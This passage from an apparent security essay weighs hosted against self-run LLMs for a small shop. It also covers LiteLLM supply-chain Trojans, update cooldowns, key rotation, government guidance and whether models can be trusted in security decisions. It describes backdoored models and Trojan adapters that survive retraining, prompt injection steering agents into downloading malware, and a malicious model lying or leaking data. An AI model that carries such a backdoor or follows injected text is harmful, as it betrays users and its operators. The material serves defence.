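Hidden circuits aren't in the table because the shop has no practical way to look for them. The easier precautions also limit the damage from threats that only researchers have demonstrated. For example, a backdoored model can't send customer data anywhere through a code tool that has no network connection.

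The order of priority would change for a different application. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 works on attacks and defences, and classified threats by severity and by the kind of application they affect. A chatbot without tools doesn't need the restrictions on generated code or the check on orders. For an application that loads a new adapter every week, the tests of model behaviour should probably rank higher.

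### Renting the model instead

Now suppose the shop replaces its own model and GPUs with a commercial provider's model but keeps the same application, database and code tool.

| Risk | Who has to prevent it | What the shop can still inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in model files | Provider | Nothing |
| A backdoor in the weights or a poisoned template | Provider, though the shop suffers the harm | Replies to its own tests |
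| A Trojan or flaw in the serving engine | Provider | Replies, but not the engine |
| A dishonest host or an altered chip | Provider and its suppliers | Attestation, if the provider offers it |
| Misuse of customers' data | Both | The contract, and audit reports if available |
| A Trojan in the gateway or the application's libraries | Shop | Its own software |
| Prompt injection and harmful generated code | Shop | Tool calls, programs and logs |

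The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that a customer can inherit weaknesses in a provider's monitoring, patching or access control. It recommends asking how the provider handles each of these and how it reports incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a cyber intelligence agency, suggests putting such requirements in the contract, along with audit rights and limits on using the customer's data for training. A large company may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small one will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms. The provider can also change those terms later, as in OWASP's example of an operator that starts training on application data unless customers opt out.

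Attestation can't restore everything the shop loses. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues point out in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) that full attestation is impractical or impossible unless the model's weights are known and the software is open source. A provider that keeps its weights secret could prove which model it is running, but the customer couldn't inspect the weights.

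The best argument for a hosted model is that somebody else maintains the serving engine. Within four months, vLLM had three flaws that could let a model repository's code run against the user's wishes, and a shop without security staff might have missed some of the fixes. The strongest commercial models also resist known prompt injections well, as GPT-5.5 did in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues. If the shop settles on one provider, it can delete the other four keys or remove the gateway, but it would then have no backup during an outage.

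A shop that runs the model itself can keep exactly the same files for years, compare the template, scan the weights and repeat a suspicious request on another engine. If the host is honest, nobody can replace the model without the shop knowing. But these advantages depend on someone doing the checks. If the shop rents GPUs, customer data still passes through another company's machines.

A small shop is therefore probably safer with a hosted model. A hospital with its own machines and security team has better reasons to run a model itself, especially if it can't send patient records to a provider.

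### When to install an update

Waiting 24 hours before installing a new release would have avoided both October's malicious LiteLLM release, which PyPI froze after 104 minutes, and the March releases. LiteLLM says the March releases were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, although others report about three hours.

To wait reliably, a developer has to pin versions, which means naming the exact version to install. Datadog, a monitoring company, warns that specifying a range of versions amounts to trusting future code. In Python, the requirement `litellm>=1.80` would have allowed the October Trojan, but `litellm==1.106.2` would not have. The developer also needs to pin the packages LiteLLM depends on, usually with a lockfile that records each one's version and hash.

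Docker images need the same care. In March, customers who ran LiteLLM's official image were not affected because it pinned its dependencies, according to a LiteLLM statement that METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* repeats. In October, the images themselves were malicious. Park's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* lists `main-stable` among the affected labels, so choosing a label that sounded cautious didn't help. An image's hash always identifies the same image, unlike a label, which can be pointed to a new one at any time.

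Tools can automate the wait. Dependabot, GitHub's update service, now waits at least three days before proposing a routine update. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known attacks between 2018 and 2026, in which a wait could have stopped most of the short-lived malicious releases. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that Renovate, a similar tool, uses three days for JavaScript packages in its recommended settings. Delays began as a way to reduce the number of update requests rather than as a security measure. Nesbitt notes that another service, Depfu, offered them for this reason in 2019.

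GitHub cautions that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainers or a compromised build system. The October attack did compromise a build system, but waiting would still have worked because people noticed the Trojan quickly. Whether waiting helps depends more on how soon people discover the attack than on how the attacker got in.

The drawback is that a wait also delays security fixes. ReversingLabs, a security vendor, quotes Vishal Agarwal, a technology executive, who says that patching fast and pinning tightly are in "structural conflict". LiteLLM users faced this conflict after the October attack, when the version they had been told was safe turned out to have a critical flaw. A developer should install a fix immediately if

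b × B > a × A,

where b is the chance that someone exploits the old flaw during the wait, B is the resulting damage, a is the chance that the new release contains a Trojan that the wait would expose, and A is the damage from that Trojan. If the gateway is open to the internet and attackers are already using the flaw, b is high. If only the shop's application can connect to the gateway, b may be low enough to wait a day. The shop can sometimes lower b itself by taking the gateway off the internet until the wait ends.

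Dependabot's default wait doesn't apply to security updates. An attacker can exploit that exception by describing a poisoned release as an urgent fix. The October attacker had owner access to LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and could probably have published a convincing security notice there. A developer should therefore confirm an urgent update with someone outside the project and try it first on a machine with no real keys.

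Any exception to the waiting period for new releases should cover one version, not a whole package. Willison (2026) notes that the JavaScript installers pnpm and Yarn let developers exempt packages they trust from the wait. Many companies might have given LiteLLM a similar exemption, and all three of its malicious releases would then have reached them without delay.

Waiting to install a package also depends on other people inspecting it right away. If inspectors start looking when the package appears, anyone who waits longer than they take to find a Trojan is safe. If the inspectors wait just as long as everyone else, the others will have installed the package before the Trojan is found. Willison (2026) describes the strategy as relying on the hope that an attack will be "spotted by someone else".

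Delaying updates works at present because automated scanners and security researchers examine new releases. Socket, another vendor, reports critics' objection that sophisticated attackers can outlast the delay. Users who watch for strange behaviour would miss a Trojan that stays inactive for a week, but a scanner that reads the code could still find it. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that developers should ask which releases deserve trust instead of delaying all of them. Sonatype sells tools for answering that question, but the point is sound. The shop can't inspect every package, but it could compare the files in each new gateway release with those in the last one. In October, it would have found three new files that Python runs or loads at startup.

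### Recovering from a Trojan

Recovery has to start quickly, because a thief may try stolen credentials within hours, as Martin reported of the October attack. A stolen key can also be misused after weeks without incident. G DATA (2026), a security company, warns that criminals may wait before using credentials, and notes that the companies affected by the March attack became known only months later. It advises replacing every password, token and key that passed through LiteLLM or a model connected to it.

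A company can do this in hours only if it already knows which keys it has. The shop's inventory might look like this:

| Secret | Where it is kept | What a thief could do with it | What to check after replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five provider keys | Gateway | Run models at the shop's expense | Each provider's usage records |
| Gateway master key | Gateway | Create accounts and redirect requests | Accounts and settings on the gateway |
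| Database password | Tool server | Read or change orders | The database's audit log |
| GPU hosting login | Deployment system | Replace the serving machine | New machines and new users |
| Code repository token | Build system | Alter the application itself | Recent changes and releases |

With that list, the shop can recover in five steps:

1. Disconnect the affected machines, and keep copies of their disks for investigation.
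2. Revoke the old keys from a clean computer, even if the assistant stops working.
3. Build new machines from versions that predate the attack, checking them against hashes stored elsewhere.
4. Create new keys and put them only on the new machines.
5. Try each old key to confirm that it no longer works, and search the logs for anyone who used it.

Putting new keys on an infected machine would give them to the attacker. Deleting the known malicious files helps, and LiteLLM advises doing so before reinstalling, according to Park's summary. (Python's installer would otherwise start the stealer.) But the October Trojan fetched new code every hour, so the attacker could have left other files that nobody has listed. Rebuilding the machine removes those too.

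The shop also needs to know which earlier state was clean. After the March attack, LiteLLM checked its previous 20 versions with help from an outside company, Veria Labs, and found no signs of compromise. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) published hashes of the verified versions, so users could rebuild without relying on their own copies.

Wang writes that during LiteLLM's recovery in October, the maintainers removed every member from their GitHub organisation except one account they were confident was safe. They had traced the tokens they believed the attacker could have reached, but decided to revoke every token for every internal system anyway. This was very disruptive, but the attack had begun with a key that staff had marked for revocation and never revoked. Testing the old key, as in the last step above, would have exposed the mistake in May.

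Replacing keys doesn't undo the effects of a Behavioural Trojan. The shop would have to return to an earlier model, then review the orders cancelled and the programs written while the suspect model was in use. David C recommends logging enough to find suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. He also recommends investigating failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine a prompt injection. A Trojan may work the first time, so a lack of failed calls is less reassuring if the model is suspect.

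### Official advice from 2025 and 2026

OWASP recommends vetting suppliers, keeping an inventory, checking hashes and signatures, testing models for their intended use, and applying fixes. The Australian Signals Directorate gives similar advice in guidance released with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency and the NCSC. It recommends model formats that can't execute code, and says these rarely have significant downsides. It also recommends a registry of tested and approved model versions.

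NIST mainly contributes a common vocabulary. The Australian guidance matches most of its risks to numbered categories in NIST's taxonomy of attacks, but it leaves poor-quality data unmatched because nobody intends it as an attack. A developer using the taxonomy would therefore need another source for accidental failures.

The 2026 advice puts more weight on limiting damage. In May, agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which warns that a phishing email could make an email-monitoring agent download malware. It advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by TinyFish). In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended minimum permissions,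 human approval for high-impact actions, and checks on third-party tools.

These documents leave the hardest choices to the developer. The 2025 guidance says each organisation should set its own priorities. It recommends testing every new model version before use and keeping software up to date with security patches, but doesn't say how long testing may delay a patch. It also recommends using trusted sources, but says they don't remove all risk. LiteLLM, for example, was a trusted source for tens of thousands of users.

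Some of the recommended measures are weaker than they sound. The 2025 guidance suggests that fine-tuning a model can reduce some poisoning, but the Trojan adapters that Dong and colleagues built survived extensive retraining. Human approval also protects less when people approve almost everything, as Claude Code users do. In the NCSC's article, David C is more sceptical than the other writers and tells readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

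### Can a model belong to the trusted computing base?

Researchers disagree about whether a system's security may ever depend on a model behaving correctly. Part of the confusion comes from the word "trusted", which here means only "relied upon". *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) includes the model's weights in the trusted computing base, yet also calls the LLM an "untrusted code generator". Both descriptions can be right, because a system can rely on a model that might not behave correctly.

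Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, make the best case for keeping models out of trust decisions. A model receives its instructions and any untrusted documents as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in that sequence reliably identifies who wrote each part, because an attacker can imitate any wording or marker. If a model has to tell commands from data by content alone, some hostile text will have a chance of passing as a command. Training can reduce that chance but can't guarantee it is zero.

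They propose that the model should only suggest actions from a fixed list. An ordinary program then calculates

σ(action, arguments, context) = allow or deny,

where the context includes the user's identity and comes from outside the model. Persuasive text has no effect on σ, so the model can suggest a forbidden action but can't carry it out.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) adds that an attacker can exploit even a small error rate. If a model blocks 99% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A real attacker can also learn from failures. But the paper acknowledges that models are already a central part of the trusted computing base in many agent systems.

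The argument for keeping models out has limits. A non-zero chance of failure isn't enough to rule a model out, because a lucky guess could also forge a digital signature. But cryptographers have good reasons to think a forgery is extremely unlikely, and nobody yet has comparable reasons to think the same about fooling a model. The guarantee also covers only actions that σ denies. Bhattarai and Vu accept that a model with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

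Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind make the best case for sometimes trusting a model. They argue that a model could act as a trusted third party for tasks that nobody can express as exact rules. Their simplest example has two people who want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. The two agree on a model and a prompt, each enters a number, and the system permits only the answers "first" and "second". The model keeps no memory afterwards. Even a malicious model could reveal only one bit through its answer, although it could still lie about who is richer.

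Cryptography already solves this small problem better. The model becomes useful when the inputs are medical notes or contracts, which cryptographic methods handle badly. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, report that running a generative model under cryptographic protection can take hundreds of seconds per token. They built a version of Shumailov and colleagues' idea using confidential computing, with a monitor that rewrites answers containing sensitive information. The system leaked very little in their tests, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points.

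Both proposals make assumptions that a Trojan could break. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for backdoors, and they admit that their guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones. Duddu and He trust the hardware manufacturer and exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. A malicious model can also leak far more information through an open-ended answer than through a choice between two words.

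Recent agent designs take opposite approaches to trusting models. *AgentKernel* (2026) puts two LLM classifiers inside the trusted computing base, where they help decide what the agent reads and which actions it may take. The paper acknowledges that nobody has measured how well these classifiers resist attack in this role. *Trident* (2026) assigns the plan, the data and the policy to separate models, one for each, and an ordinary program checks everything they produce. One of these models still writes the policy. It never reads untrusted data, which protects it from prompt injection but not from a Trojan in its weights.

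A developer can settle much of this by considering one guarantee at a time. A program can ensure that customers cancel only their own orders by comparing two account numbers, so the shop doesn't need a model for that. But if the shop wants to give refunds only for genuine complaints, a person or a model has to read them, and if a model does, the guarantee depends on the model. The shop can limit the cost of mistakes by capping automatic refunds at $50 and sending larger claims to an employee. If it can't tolerate even those mistakes, the task may not be a good use for an LLM, as David C advises.
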